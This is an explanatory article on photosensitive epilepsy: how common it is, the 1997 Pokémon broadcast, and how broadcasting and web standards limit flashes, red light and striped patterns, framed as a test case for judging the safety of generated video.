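# Rare susceptible groups and averaged safety metrics: photosensitive seizures as a test case for evaluating generated media

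## Who has seizures from flashing images, and how many people is that?

Photosensitive epilepsy is a form of epilepsy in which flashing light, rapid colour change or regular patterns can provoke seizures. The usual estimate is that about one person in 4,000 has it. A cartoon, game or computer-generated video clip with the wrong kind of flashing can play to thousands of people without incident and then put one viewer in hospital, which makes it hard to judge whether a video generator is safe. The people whom a given output can harm in this way are called the susceptible group, and here that group is small. An averaged metric, which is a single score formed by taking the mean over people, outputs or frames, hardly changes when a harm is this rare. Red-teaming, the practice of deliberately searching for inputs that make a system produce harmful outputs, can also miss the danger, because a tester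 without the condition can watch a dangerous clip and notice only some discomfort. Safety evaluation therefore depends heavily on how many people are in the susceptible group and whether anyone could identify them beforehand.

### The brain response and the seizure

In a seizure, large numbers of nerve cells in the brain fire together when they should not. The most familiar kind is the tonic-clonic seizure, in which the person loses consciousness, stiffens and jerks. About 80% of the seizures that visual stimuli provoke are tonic-clonic, according to *Visually sensitive seizures*, a 2022 review by Fisher, Acharya and colleagues for the US charity the Epilepsy Foundation. The rest include absence seizures, which look like a few seconds of blank staring, and myoclonic seizures, which are brief muscle jerks. Most seizures are not dangerous in themselves. But a person who loses awareness while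 driving or swimming can die, according to *Frequently asked questions and answers on Visually-Provoked (Photosensitive) epilepsy*, written for patients in 2025 by Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité, Acharya and much the same group of specialists.

Photosensitivity is an abnormal brain response to flashing light, colour change or regular patterns. Nobody fully understands the mechanism. According to Fisher and colleagues (2022), to provoke a seizure an image must drive a large response in the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes sight, and make the cells there respond in step. Flicker does both. A striped pattern that drifts steadily in one direction also produces a large response and makes viewers uncomfortable, but it does not provoke seizures, presumably because it does not synchronise the cells. In photosensitive people, the visual cortex is already more excitable than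 usual. When the synchronised activity covers more than a critical area of cortex, which varies from person to person, it becomes the kind of discharge seen in epilepsy.

Doctors test for photosensitivity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. During the recording, a technician flashes a lamp at the patient in short bursts at different rates. In some people, the EEG then shows spikes, sometimes followed by slow waves. Abnormal brain-wave activity that flashing light or patterns evoke during an EEG is called the photoparoxysmal response, whether or not the person has a seizure. It ranges from small spikes at the back of the head to discharges across the whole brain, and specialists now regard the mildest grade as normal.

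The EEG response "is not itself a seizure", according to Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and colleagues, though it does mark a higher risk of having one. Schwartzman, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings*, make the same distinction and add that the response does not amount to a diagnosis of epilepsy. Neurologists use "photosensitivity" for both the EEG discharges and seizures in daily life, according to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, so two papers that report rates of photosensitivity may have counted quite different people.

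*Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of giving the flashing-light test to 398 children with epilepsy at a hospital in Changchun, China. Of these, 31 were diagnosed with photosensitive epilepsy. During the test, 13 of the 31 had a visible seizure, and the other 18 showed only the abnormal trace. However, the distinction between an abnormal trace and a seizure may not be sharp. In an experiment that the 2022 review describes, people did a simple motor task during the flashing, and their movements lagged while the abnormal waves lasted. The experimenters concluded that the waves were seizures that a casual observer would miss.

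The count depends heavily on whether it includes everyone with a photoparoxysmal response on an EEG or only people with photosensitive epilepsy. One study of 743 healthy children aged 1 to 15, none of whom had epilepsy, found the response in 8.3% of them, more often in girls and in children over ten. Photosensitive epilepsy affects about one person in 4,000, so the response was over 300 times as common among these children as the epilepsy is in the population. The response is much less common in adults. *Photosensitivity* (Verrotti, Beccaria and colleagues, 2012) collected results from air forces, which record EEGs from people who apply to fly. Among 13,658 men who applied to Britain's Royal Air Force, 48 had the response (0.35%), and the rates among male applicants in the Netherlands and India were 0.5% and 0.7%. These applicants were healthy young men, so one would expect low rates. Older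 studies of children may also have counted mild responses that a specialist today would consider normal.

Most people with the EEG finding alone seem to stay well. One team followed 33 seizure-free people with the finding for six to twelve years, and Verrotti and colleagues followed 14 children for about seven years. Nobody in either study had a seizure. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 47 people, there could easily have been no seizures even if the true risk were several per cent.

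The EEG test also misses some susceptible people. In a study that Fisher and colleagues cite, only 52% of 35 people who had had a seizure while playing a video game showed the response. Counting abnormal EEGs would therefore overstate the size of the susceptible group many times over and still leave out some of its members.

### Where "one in 4,000" comes from

The commonly quoted figure of 1 in 4000 is a prevalence, meaning the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. In 2022 Fisher and colleagues attributed it to "studies from England in the 1990s" and gave three references. The first is *Photosensitive Epilepsy*, a 1994 book by Graham Harding and Peter Jeavons. The second is *Photosensitive epilepsy and image safety* (2010), by Harding and a co-author, whose abstract asserts the figure. The third is a 1971 Swedish study of EEGs in healthy children, which did not count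 epilepsy and seems to have been cited by mistake. That leaves only the book and the later article, both co-written by Harding. Hayashi, Miura and colleagues (2018), in *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, also credit the figure to the 1994 book.

Harding also co-wrote an earlier review for the Epilepsy Foundation, *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (Fisher, Harding and colleagues, 2005), which estimated that about one person in 10,000 has seizures from light, and one in 4,000 among people aged 5 to 24. Its 2022 successor gave "up to 1 in 4000" for the whole population. *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*, a 2025 review, still puts lifetime prevalence at about one in 10,000.

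The 2022 reviewers added that the true prevalence may be higher because of selection bias. Studies in EEG clinics include people whom a doctor has referred, usually after a dramatic seizure. A child who stares blankly for five seconds in front of a television, or someone whose arm jerks once, may never be referred. A proper count would need a random sample of the population, and even then laboratory tests would measure brain responses, which are a poor proxy for seizures in daily life. Fisher and colleagues put better studies of prevalence at the top of their list of unmet needs, which suggests that little new counting has been done.

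Multiplying the share of people who have epilepsy by the share of those who are photosensitive gives a rough check on the figure. *Photosensitive epilepsy* (2025), a public leaflet from the British charity Epilepsy Society, says that about 1 in 100 people have epilepsy and around 3% of those have the photosensitive kind, which gives about one person in 3,300. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and colleagues use 2%, which gives one in 5,000. The 2005 review gave a range of 2% to 14% for the share of people with epilepsy in whom light or pattern can trigger a seizure, and 14% would mean about one person in 700. These percentages come from clinics with the same selection problem, so the check is only partly independent.

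The evidence is better for new cases. After reports in 1992 of seizures during a Nintendo game, Quirk and colleagues ran a prospective national study in Britain, published in 1995. They looked for people with newly presenting seizures who also had a photoparoxysmal response. The annual incidence was 1.1 new cases per 100,000 people, or about 2% of all new cases of epilepsy. Among people aged 7 to 19, it was 5.7 per 100,000, or about 10% of new epilepsy cases in that age group. Verrotti and colleagues called this study the only population-based incidence study on record.

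The 2022 review misprints the figure for children aged 7 to 19 as "5.7%". If that referred to all children, it would be a thousand times too high and mean that one in every 18 developed the condition, and if it referred to new epilepsy cases, it would contradict the 10%. Verrotti and colleagues give 5.7 per 100,000, as do Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2022 review. The abstract of *Photosensitive epilepsy and image safety* is consistent with that rate. It describes the condition as more than five times as common among 7- to 19-year-olds, and 5.7 is a little over five times 1.1.

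A prevalence of one in 4,000, or 25 per 100,000, is consistent with 1.1 new cases per 100,000 a year if a case lasts about 23 years on average. Whether that is plausible depends on how many people outgrow the condition, which specialists dispute. Harding's 2010 abstract reports that fewer than 25% of patients lose their photosensitivity in their twenties. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and colleagues reply that most studies find more than half of those affected in childhood outgrow it. The 2022 reviewers found the main study supporting the lower figure hard to interpret, because it included many relatives of patients and counted minor spikes as continuing photosensitivity. If about half of cases fade by the mid-twenties, an average of 23 years is roughly right. If three-quarters last for life, the average would be nearly 50 years and the prevalence closer to one in 2,000. The British study also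 counted some people whose first seizure had nothing to do with light, and excluding them would lower the implied prevalence.

So one in 4,000 is a reasonable working figure, though it could be too high or too low by a factor of two or three. In an audience of ten million, that is 2,500 people, compared with 1,000 under the lower estimate.

The one-in-4,000 figure describes people and sets no threshold for images. A clip is not acceptable just because only one frame in 4,000 flashes, or because 3,999 of 4,000 viewers watched it unharmed. The numerical limits on flashes, red light and patterns come from laboratory measurements and broadcasting rules.

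### Age, sex and type of epilepsy

The risk varies widely with age, and no real audience is a random sample of the population. Most people who develop photosensitive epilepsy do so between the ages of 7 and 19, according to the Epilepsy Society, and Verrotti and colleagues put the peak age of onset at around 12. In a series of consecutive EEG recordings from children without brain injury, the photoparoxysmal response also became more common with age, rising from 1% of those under five (53 of 5,055) to 3.5% between five and ten and 4.6% between ten and fifteen. It appeared in 1.2% of 5,950 recordings from patients over fifteen with epilepsy.

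Females are about twice as likely as males to have the condition, and several studies single out girls at the start of puberty. Zhang and colleagues' Changchun series included 24 girls and 7 boys. Seizures from video games, however, are reported more often in males, possibly because boys played more video games at the time of the studies. *Photosensitivity and self-induction in patients aged 50 and older* (van Asch, Spetgens and colleagues, 2024) also found no excess of women among its patients. In 44% of them, the photoparoxysmal response was part of an epilepsy that had begun in adulthood.

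Photosensitivity also runs in families. Identical twins almost always share it, and siblings of an affected person have about five times the usual risk. A quarter of the children of photosensitive women show the EEG response, and about half of those children later develop epilepsy.

Photosensitivity varies most by type of epilepsy. It occurs mainly in generalised epilepsies, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start, rather than in focal epilepsies, in which seizures begin in a particular area. It is especially common in certain generalised syndromes, such as juvenile myoclonic epilepsy, which begins in adolescence with jerks of the limbs. Nearly all patients with Jeavons syndrome, a rare childhood epilepsy with jerking of the eyelids, are photosensitive. The table gives the share of patients with a photoparoxysmal response in three studies that Verrotti and colleagues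 compare.

| Type of epilepsy | Wolf and Goosses, 1986 (all ages) | Shiraishi and colleagues, 2001 (Japan, all ages) | Stephani and colleagues, 2004 (children and adolescents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised epilepsies | 15% | 5.6% (idiopathic forms only) | 46% |
| Focal epilepsies | 3% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Juvenile myoclonic epilepsy | 30% | 17.4% | 50% |
| Childhood absence epilepsy | 18% | not given | 44% |
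| Tonic-clonic seizures on awakening | not given | 7.6% | 74% |

All three studies found much higher rates in generalised epilepsies than in focal ones, but they agree on little else. The rate for juvenile myoclonic epilepsy ranges from 17% to 50%, and the studies differ on which syndrome has the highest rate. Part of the spread must come from age, since the column with the highest rates is also the one without adults. Part must also come from method, because the Japanese team counted only responses that spread across the brain. The 2022 review by Fisher and colleagues gives a range of 0.6% to 30% for the response among people with epilepsy in general, and attributes it to both the mix of patients and the way laboratories run the test.

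Even with that much noise, a patient with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy is roughly 50 to 140 times as likely to show the abnormal response as a young man who applies to the Royal Air Force. A children's programme therefore draws a higher share of susceptible viewers than the evening news does. In 1997 a Japanese broadcaster ran what Verrotti and colleagues call an inadvertent "experiment-in-nature" on such an audience.

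### The Pokémon broadcast of December 1997

On 16 December 1997 TV Tokyo showed an episode of the cartoon series *Pokémon* in which the screen flashed red and blue during a rocket-launch scene. Verrotti and colleagues say the colours changed 12.5 times a second, while Hayashi and colleagues describe a red and cyan image that blinked at 12 cycles a second. The first figure is for single colour changes and the second is for whole cycles. Both papers give a duration of four seconds.

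Hospitals saw 685 children, of whom 560 had had seizures. The others had migraine, distorted vision, nausea or similar complaints. TV Tokyo apologised the next day and suspended the series, as Time recounted. Broadcasters then worked with medical officials to write guidelines for animated programmes.

Accounts of the incident sometimes give a much larger number, treating all of the some 12,000 people who reported feeling ill as victims of the flashing. Radford and Bartholomew studied the wider outbreak in *Pokémon Contagion* and concluded that photosensitive epilepsy accounted for only a minuscule fraction of it. They attribute most of the rest to anxiety that spread after dramatic news reports about a relatively small number of genuine seizures. Their argument, based on the breadth and pattern of the complaints, doesn't cast doubt on the hospital seizures, but it does mean that the 12,000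 figure can't be used to estimate how many viewers were photosensitive.

About seven million children were watching. The 560 seizures amount to 0.008% of them, or one child in 12,500, and all 685 hospital visits amount to about one in 10,000. Verrotti and colleagues, citing a later survey, write that the incident suggests a seizure rate of roughly one per thousand among Japanese people under 18. That rate is inconsistent with the numbers they print beside it, because one per thousand of the audience would be 7,000 children with seizures. The 12,000 reports of any symptom are closer to that rate, at 1.7 per thousand.

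The rate of one in 12,500 from the broadcast is compatible with both prevalence estimates, so it cannot show which is right. If one young person in 4,000 is susceptible, seven million children would include 1,750 of them, and roughly a third had a seizure that brought them to hospital. If the figure is one in 10,000, there were 700 susceptible children, and four-fifths of them did. Not every susceptible child would have been looking at the screen in those four seconds, or sitting close enough for the flashing to fill much of the view, and a child who had a short absence seizure at home would not have been taken to hospital. Photosensitivity may also be less common in Japan, where EEG studies of epilepsy patients find lower rates than in Europe.

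Only 24% of those who had a seizure during the cartoon had ever had one before, according to the 2005 review by Fisher and colleagues. Hayashi and colleagues cite a 1999 survey by Takada and colleagues in which 76% of the seizures were first episodes and most were tonic-clonic. If that share held for all 560 children, about 425 of them had never had a seizure before, and their parents would have had no earlier seizure as a warning.

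Testing beforehand would not have found all of them either. A contributor to Epilepsy Magazine notes that more than a quarter of the affected children had no earlier seizures and showed no photoparoxysmal response on the standard test. That test used flashes of a single colour, whereas the cartoon alternated red and blue. Later experiments on some of the affected children confirmed that the combination of colours mattered. In a smaller clinical study, *Photosensitive fits elicited by TV animation* (1998), EEG testing after the broadcast confirmed the response in only 12 of 20 patients aged 6 to 30. Thirteen of the 20 had had convulsions, and seven had other symptoms, mainly nausea or vomiting.

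### Members who do not know they belong

A person can be photosensitive for years without knowing it, either because they have never seen a strong enough stimulus or because their seizures were too small to notice. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and colleagues raise the second possibility with patients. Most people never have an EEG, and when one does reveal photosensitivity, it is often by chance. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité wrote in *Photosensitivity in epilepsy* (1989) that doctors find it "more or less accidentally" in about 5% of people with epilepsy.

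Case reports describe patients who would not have said they had photosensitive epilepsy before a flashing light triggered a seizure. Hayashi and colleagues were testing a 34-year-old man's eyesight, using flickering light to measure the response of his retina, when his arms became paralysed, his legs began to convulse and he lost consciousness. He mentioned only afterwards that he had lost consciousness in seizures four years earlier. A later EEG was normal. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, from 2025, includes a girl with normal development who first became blank and unresponsive at the age of nine, on a spinning fairground ride among strobe lights. A novelty pen with a flashing red light triggered her second episode.

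This limits what anyone can learn from people who screen themselves. Schwartzman and colleagues gathered figures from two companies that sell stroboscopic light sessions, in which customers watch flicker through closed eyelids to see the visual patterns it produces. One company reported nine medically important or otherwise notable events in about 3.8 million sessions, and the other reported five in more than 400,000. Both companies set a minimum age of 18 and screened for a history of epilepsy, so the sessions left out the ages of highest risk and most people with a diagnosis. Many sessions were repeat visits by people who had already completed one unharmed. The companies also relied on customers to report problems, and the researchers warn against using the counts to estimate how often seizures happen or whether the screening works. The response to four seconds of a children's cartoon is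 better evidence of the risk to an unscreened audience.

Epidemiologists can estimate how many people in a large audience are photosensitive, and they know that many of them will be about twelve years old and that more will be girls than boys. But they can't identify these people individually, and in most cases neither can the families. *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), the Epilepsy Foundation's latest consensus statement, calls these seizures both an individual and a public health problem. They are a public health problem because of the people who are undiagnosed. A warning before a video helps viewers who already have a diagnosis, but not a child who has yet to have a first seizure. A safety test that relies on users to report epilepsy or complain has the same limitation. Protecting undiagnosed viewers has to start with the image, which can be measured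 without knowing who will watch it.

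## Which flashes and patterns are hazardous, and how were the limits set?

Whether an image can provoke a seizure depends mainly on how fast it flashes, how much its brightness changes, how much of the viewer's visual field it fills, and whether it contains deep red or bold stripes. Anyone with the video file can measure or estimate these factors. Broadcasters and standards bodies have set numerical limits on them, and most of these limits are based on tests on photosensitive patients between the 1970s and the 1990s.

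### What makes an image provocative

The best data are on flash rate. Jeavons and Harding flashed a lamp at 170 photosensitive patients and recorded who showed a photoparoxysmal response at each rate. The table combines results from three later works: Harding, Fisher and colleagues' 2005 consensus statement for the Epilepsy Foundation, a 2007 conference version of *Photosensitive epilepsy and image safety*, and Jordan and Vanderheiden's *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (2024), which compares the main safety standards.

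| Flashes per second | Photosensitive patients who responded |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 16 | nearly 90% |
| 50 | 49% |
| 60 | 15% |
| 65 | 4% |

These are percentages of people already known to be photosensitive, and they refer to EEG responses, not seizures. The high figure at 50 flashes a second mattered when televisions used cathode-ray tubes, because European sets refreshed the picture 50 times a second, whatever the programme. Most modern screens have little or no flicker of this kind, so the danger now comes mainly from the content.

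The size of the brightness change is harder to study with a clinic lamp. Luminance, the amount of light that a surface sends towards the eye, is measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m2). The standards assume that white on an ordinary television is 200 cd/m2, whereas the lamps in EEG clinics range from 400 to 10,000 or more. Researchers therefore relied on experiments that showed patients striped patterns and varied the difference in brightness between the light and dark bars. The change in the Pokémon scene was only about 25 cd/m2, according to Jordan and Vanderheiden, which suggests that its colours played a large part in causing the seizures.

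Area matters because the flashing has to engage enough of the visual cortex. Flashing at the centre of the gaze matters most, since a large part of the cortex serves it. The two halves of the brain react independently, so flashing in only the left or right half of the view is about as provocative as flashing in all of it. Specialists measure area in steradians, a unit of solid angle, which describes how much of the view an object takes up at a given distance. The critical value in the 2005 consensus is 0.006 steradians, a quarter of the central ten degrees of vision. At arm's length, that is a disc about 6 cm across. Both eyes usually have to see the flashing, as 67% of patients showed no sensitivity when they looked with one eye.

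Early experiments with red light gave conflicting results. Harding and Jeavons found no significant difference between colours of equal luminance, but Takahashi and Tsukahara reported in 1980 that deep red light provoked responses even when dim. Jordan and Vanderheiden attribute the conflict to experimenters using "red" for different wavelengths. Light of very long wavelength excites only one of the eye's three types of colour receptor, without the inhibitory effect that the other two would add. After the Pokémon broadcast, researchers examined the television sets in the homes of 13 photosensitive children. The sets of those who had had seizures emitted more far-red light than the others. Redness may not be the whole explanation. Haigh and colleagues replotted an earlier experiment with coloured flashes and found that the distance between the two colours accounted for 75% of the variance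 in responses.

Some people also react to patterns that do not flash. In 1953 doctors described a boy who had seizures when he gazed at striped curtains or his father's tie. In a study of 163 people with a history of light-induced seizures, which Fisher and colleagues cite in their 2022 review, 85% had epileptic discharges in response to flashes and 44% in response to patterns. High-contrast stripes with light and dark bars of equal width are the most likely to provoke a response. The width of the bars also matters, and researchers measure it as the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the field of view. People are most sensitive to between one and ten pairs per degree, with a peak at two to four. Stripes that move back and forth, or whose light and dark bars swap places, are worse than still ones.

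Flicker and bold stripes may provoke seizures partly because they are rare in nature. The 2022 reviewers suggest that the visual system evolved to process natural scenes efficiently, while these images concentrate their energy at the flicker rates and stripe widths to which it is most sensitive. Even in healthy people, they cause discomfort and a large rise in blood flow to the visual cortex. In photosensitive people, the process that normally limits the response to strong input may fail. Consistent with this account, patterns evoke larger electrical responses in photosensitive patients than in other people, and weak magnetic pulses to the head more readily make these patients see spots of light. The numerical limits, however, are based mostly on which patients responded to which images, and only slightly on a theory of why they did.

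### The international limits for television

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes limits that broadcasters worldwide can adopt. It first issued them in 2005, and the current version is *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (BT.1702-3, 2023).

To apply it, a checker first looks for flashes. A flash is a rise in luminance followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise. If the darker of the two images is below 160 cd/m2, the flash counts when they differ by 20 cd/m2 or more. Above 160, ITU uses Michelson contrast instead, because a step of 20 is less visible against a brighter background. Michelson contrast is the difference between the two luminances divided by their sum, and the flash counts when it exceeds 1/17. The two rules agree at the boundary, since a flash between 160 and 180 has a contrast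 of 20/340, or 1/17. A contrast above 1/17 means that the brighter image exceeds the darker one by more than an eighth. If the darker image is at 400 cd/m2, the brighter one has to go above 450.

The contrast rule applies only to high dynamic range (HDR) video, a group of formats for screens that can show much brighter highlights. A change between 165 and 200 cd/m2 therefore counts as a flash in an HDR programme but not in standard video. ITU gives no reason for the difference.

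A sequence fails only if it has both more than three flashes (more than six changes in luminance) within any one-second period and simultaneously flashing areas that add up to more than 25% of the screen. Three flashes in a second are therefore acceptable on the whole screen, and faster flashing is acceptable if it covers no more than 25% of it. Fast cuts between scenes also count if they make areas of the screen flash. ITU clarifies that flashes are acceptable at any brightness or size if they start at least 334 milliseconds apart on 60 Hz systems, or 360 milliseconds on 50 Hz systems.

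Because the rule covers "any" one-second period, the checker in effect slides a one-second window along the clip and judges the clip by its worst second, even if the rest is an hour of calm footage. A promotional film for the London Olympics, shown in 2007, included a little over two seconds of multicoloured flashes as a diver hit the water. *Photosensitive epilepsy and image safety* reports that thirty people complained of seizures and calls it the worst incident in Britain up to then.

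A change to or from a saturated red is potentially harmful whatever the luminance. ITU does not define "saturated red", and it concedes in an annex that checkers will probably need more explicit criteria. It also warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be a risk even when the flashes stay within the limits, but it sets no stricter limits for longer sequences because nobody knows how the risk accumulates.

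The main text only describes the patterns, as clearly visible light and dark stripes, straight or curved, including rows of dots. The numerical limits are in an attachment, which ITU labels informative and attributes to the practice of "some administrations". A pattern is potentially harmful if it has more than five light-dark pairs and covers more than 40% of the screen, or more than 25% if the stripes flash, oscillate, change direction or reverse in contrast. The light and dark bars must also differ in brightness by at least as much as the two halves of a flash. Patterns that flow smoothly in one direction are exempt. But in 2005 Harding, Fisher and colleagues wrote that, on television, drifting patterns seem in practice to be about as risky as still ones, and they advised no more than eight pairs for both.

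### A worked example

Digital video stores brightness as code values. In the ten-bit format that ITU uses, 64 is black and 940 is white. A table in the recommendation gives the luminance for each code. In standard video, code 300 corresponds to 8.59 cd/m2, code 420 to 23.04 and code 500 to 37.48.

For example, a clip might run at 30 frames per second, with 30% of the screen alternating between codes 300 and 500 every three frames. Each full cycle lasts six frames, so there are five flashes a second. The luminance difference is 37.48 − 8.59 = 28.89 cd/m2, and the darker image is far below 160 cd/m2. The clip fails because it exceeds the limits on brightness change, rate and area. Bringing any one of these within its limit would be enough to make it pass.

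| Codes | Frames at each level | Difference (cd/m2) | Flashes per second | Share of screen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 500 | 3 | 28.9 | 5 | 30% | fails |
| 420 and 500 | 3 | 14.4 | 5 | 30% | passes |
| 300 and 500 | 6 | 28.9 | 2.5 | 30% | passes |
| 300 and 500 | 3 | 28.9 | 5 | 20% | passes |

Codes must be converted to luminance because the same difference in code can produce different changes in luminance. Going from code 420 to 500 adds 14.4 cd/m2, but going from 860 to 940, at the top of the range, adds 41.1 cd/m2. The change also depends on the format. ITU's table includes two HDR formats, HLG and PQ. Codes 420 and 500 differ by 19.3 cd/m2 in HLG, just under the limit, and by 55.4 cd/m2 in PQ, well over it, so a checker who does not know the format could pass a clip that should fail.

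The clip's average brightness does not reveal the problem. The part that alternates between codes 300 and 500 has a mean luminance of 23.0 cd/m2, the same as a still grey rectangle at code 420.

### Where the numbers came from, and whom they protect

Britain had the first of these rules. In 1993 a television advertisement for the snack Pot Noodle caused seizures in at least three people. The Independent Television Commission (ITC), which then regulated commercial television, issued guidance the following year. The revised version, ITC's *Guidance Note for Licensees on Flashing Images and Regular Patterns in Television* (2001), already contains the 20 and 160 cd/m2 thresholds, the limits of three flashes and a quarter of the screen, and the pattern limits, often in the words ITU uses now.

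*Characterizing the Flashing Television Images that Precipitate Seizures* (Binnie, Emmett and colleagues, 2002) explains the reasoning behind the 2001 revision. The team drew on clinical studies, statistics on typical broadcast images, and video sequences that people had linked to seizures. For each feature of a flash, they estimated how many photosensitive people would still respond at a given value. Jordan and Vanderheiden set out the results.

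The rate limit is based on the 170 patients. Only 3% of them responded at three flashes a second, but the proportion rises steeply at higher rates. The British authorities judged 3% to be what the 2005 consensus calls "an acceptably small risk". At a brightness change of 20 cd/m2, about 7% of the people who respond to full black-and-white flashing might still respond. The area limit is the weakest of the three. When a quarter of the screen flashes at the worst rate and full brightness, an estimated 39% of the people who would respond to a whole 60-inch television would still respond. The 2005 consensus describes this limit as protecting about 60% of the population at risk.

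Binnie and colleagues concluded that only 0.1% of the people who respond to the most provocative flicker would remain at risk from a programme that conformed to the guidelines. They assumed that the three features act independently. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.03 × 0.07 × 0.39 = 0.0008, or 0.08%, which is close to their figure.

This estimate is probably too optimistic. The experiments generally varied one feature at a time and kept the others at highly provocative values, so there are few data on how the features combine. A patient who responds to unusually slow flashing may well also respond to unusually dim flashing, in which case multiplication understates the number left at risk. Even so, the share of patients who respond to flashing at or below all three limits should not exceed 3%, since only 3% respond at the rate limit when the other features are at their most provocative.

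A more serious problem is that a clip can pass by meeting only one of the three limits. Flashing that is bright and fast but covers slightly less than a quarter of the screen complies with the rule, and for such a clip the relevant estimate is 39%, not 0.1%. Few programmes are likely to contain such flashing by accident, but a pass does not mean that a clip is safe for nearly everyone who is photosensitive.

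Jordan and Vanderheiden used the 2002 model to estimate what share of people with photosensitive epilepsy would respond if a quarter of the screen flashed at the most provocative rate and brightness. The estimate depends partly on the screen, because a quarter of a computer monitor fills much more of the view than a quarter of a television across the room.

| Screen and viewing distance | Estimated share who respond |
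|---|---|
| 20-inch television at seven times its height | 12% |
| 60-inch television at five times its height | 23% |
| 65-inch widescreen television at 3.2 times its height | 42% |
| Smartphone at 32 cm | 23% |
| Tablet at 37 cm, the average for children | 51% |
| 19-inch computer display at 68 cm | 57% |
| Virtual-reality headset | 100% |

These figures are rough. For a 60-inch television, the table gives 23%, while the 2002 team estimated 39% using the same model. But the figures clearly show that screen size matters, which conflicts with the claim in *Photosensitive epilepsy and image safety* that it makes no difference because any television from 20 to 60 inches already fills the central ten degrees of vision. A limit of 25% of the screen made sense for the living rooms of the 1990s, but it protects viewers much less well at a desk.

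The red rule has no comparable curve behind it. The 2005 consensus lists changes to or from saturated red as a risk, but states that the role of colour had not yet been quantified well enough to support recommendations. The pattern limits have better support. *Characterizing the patterned images that precipitate seizures* (2005), by Wilkins, Emmett and Harding, extended the flicker model to stripes, and the 2005 consensus based a simpler rule on this work. The rule applies to patterns that last at least half a second, cover more than 0.006 steradians and have light stripes brighter than 50 cd/m2. It allows five pairs of stripes if they flash, oscillate, change direction or reverse in contrast, and eight if they stay still or drift smoothly in one direction. The group calculated that eight still pairs are about as risky as five that oscillate or change direction. The half-second threshold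 came from Wilkins's and Harding's experience that shorter exposures very rarely caused discharges. The ITU has not adopted this version of the rule.

All of these estimates are proportions of photosensitive people. Jeavons and Harding tested the people who could come to harm and looked for the flash rate at which few of them responded. If they had tested 170 members of the public instead, they would probably have seen few responses at any flash rate and might have concluded that flashing was harmless. Their approach seems to have worked. Wilkins, Emmett and Harding write that the guidelines have reduced the incidence of seizures in Britain and Japan, and the Epilepsy Society now lists British television programmes among things not generally likely to trigger one.

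ITU acknowledges that the limits cannot protect the most susceptible viewers. A few people respond to a single bright flash, and any limit strict enough to protect them would rule out ordinary television.

### How the standards differ

Jordan and Vanderheiden compare five sets of limits: the ITU's; those of Ofcom, which replaced the ITC as Britain's broadcasting regulator; the joint guidelines of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and the country's commercial broadcasters' association; ISO 9241-391, an international standard for images on any display; and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

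| Standard | Change that counts | Flashes allowed per second | Area above which the limit applies | Saturated red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 20 cd/m2, darker image below 160 | 3 | 25% of screen | not defined |
| ITU | the same, plus 1/17 contrast for HDR | 3 | 25% of screen | not defined |
| Japan, moderate change | 10–20% of brightness | 5, for up to 2 seconds | 25% of screen | "particular care" |
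| Japan, larger change | over 20% of brightness | 3, or 1.5 if 80% or more of the screen changes | 25% of screen | "particular care" |
| ISO 9241-391 | 20 cd/m2, darker image below 160 | 3 | 25% of screen | defined |
| WCAG 2.2 | 10% of maximum luminance, darker image below 80% | 3 | a quarter of any ten-degree field | defined |

The Japanese rules for standard video differ most. They are looser for moderate flashing, which they allow at five flashes a second for two seconds, and stricter for changes that fill most of the screen. In the lamp experiments, 11% of patients responded at five flashes a second and 3% at three, although the lamp was much brighter than moderate flashing on a screen. Japanese checkers also measure brightness as a percentage of the video signal rather than as light. A step from black to code 240 is 20% of the signal range but only about 4 cd/m2, so it counts as a flash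 only in Japan. The worked example gives the same result with both measures, because its two steps are 23% and 9% of the signal.

WCAG matches the broadcasting rules on brightness, since 10% of an assumed 200 cd/m2 is 20 cd/m2, but it is much stricter on area. Its limit applies to any ten-degree part of the view, wherever the viewer is looking. On the guidelines' reference monitor, 21,824 flashing pixels within one such area, just under 3% of the screen, are enough to reach the limit. A bright, fast-flashing square that fills a tenth of a monitor would therefore pass Ofcom's rule and fail WCAG's. Jordan and Vanderheiden estimate that, on a 19-inch computer display, flashing at the WCAG area limit leaves at most about 16% of sensitive people at risk, compared with 57% under the 25% rule. They also recommend the WCAG measure for virtual reality. However, the WCAG flash criterion sets no limit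 on still stripes.

Only ISO and WCAG define saturated red precisely enough for a computer to detect it. A colour qualifies if R/(R + G + B) ≥ 0.8, where R, G and B are the intensities of its red, green and blue channels. The two colours in a red flash must also be more than 0.2 apart on a colour chart where distances roughly match the differences people see, a threshold both standards have used since 2023. Older versions of WCAG used another formula, under which a change between two shades of red could count as a flash.

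The evidence for these numbers is thin. In *Proposal*, their draft arguing for the new measure, Jordan and Vanderheiden (2022) report that they could not find the document in which the old formula may have originated. The source of the 80% threshold is also unclear, and the threshold classes some oranges, magentas and near-blacks as saturated red. Jordan and Vanderheiden preferred the ISO distance partly because the few experiments on red flashes had all paired red with very different colours. Changes between similar reds have therefore not been tested, and it is unknown whether they are safe.

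According to the same draft, a short animation may be harmless when it plays once but hazardous when it loops, because the jump from the last frame to the first adds another change. A video that looks small on a page may fill the screen when the viewer enlarges it, so the draft advises testing at the largest size. It also warns against applying the WCAG percentage directly to HDR video. In PQ, where maximum luminance is 10,000 cd/m2, a 10% change would be 1,000 cd/m2, fifty times the usual limit.

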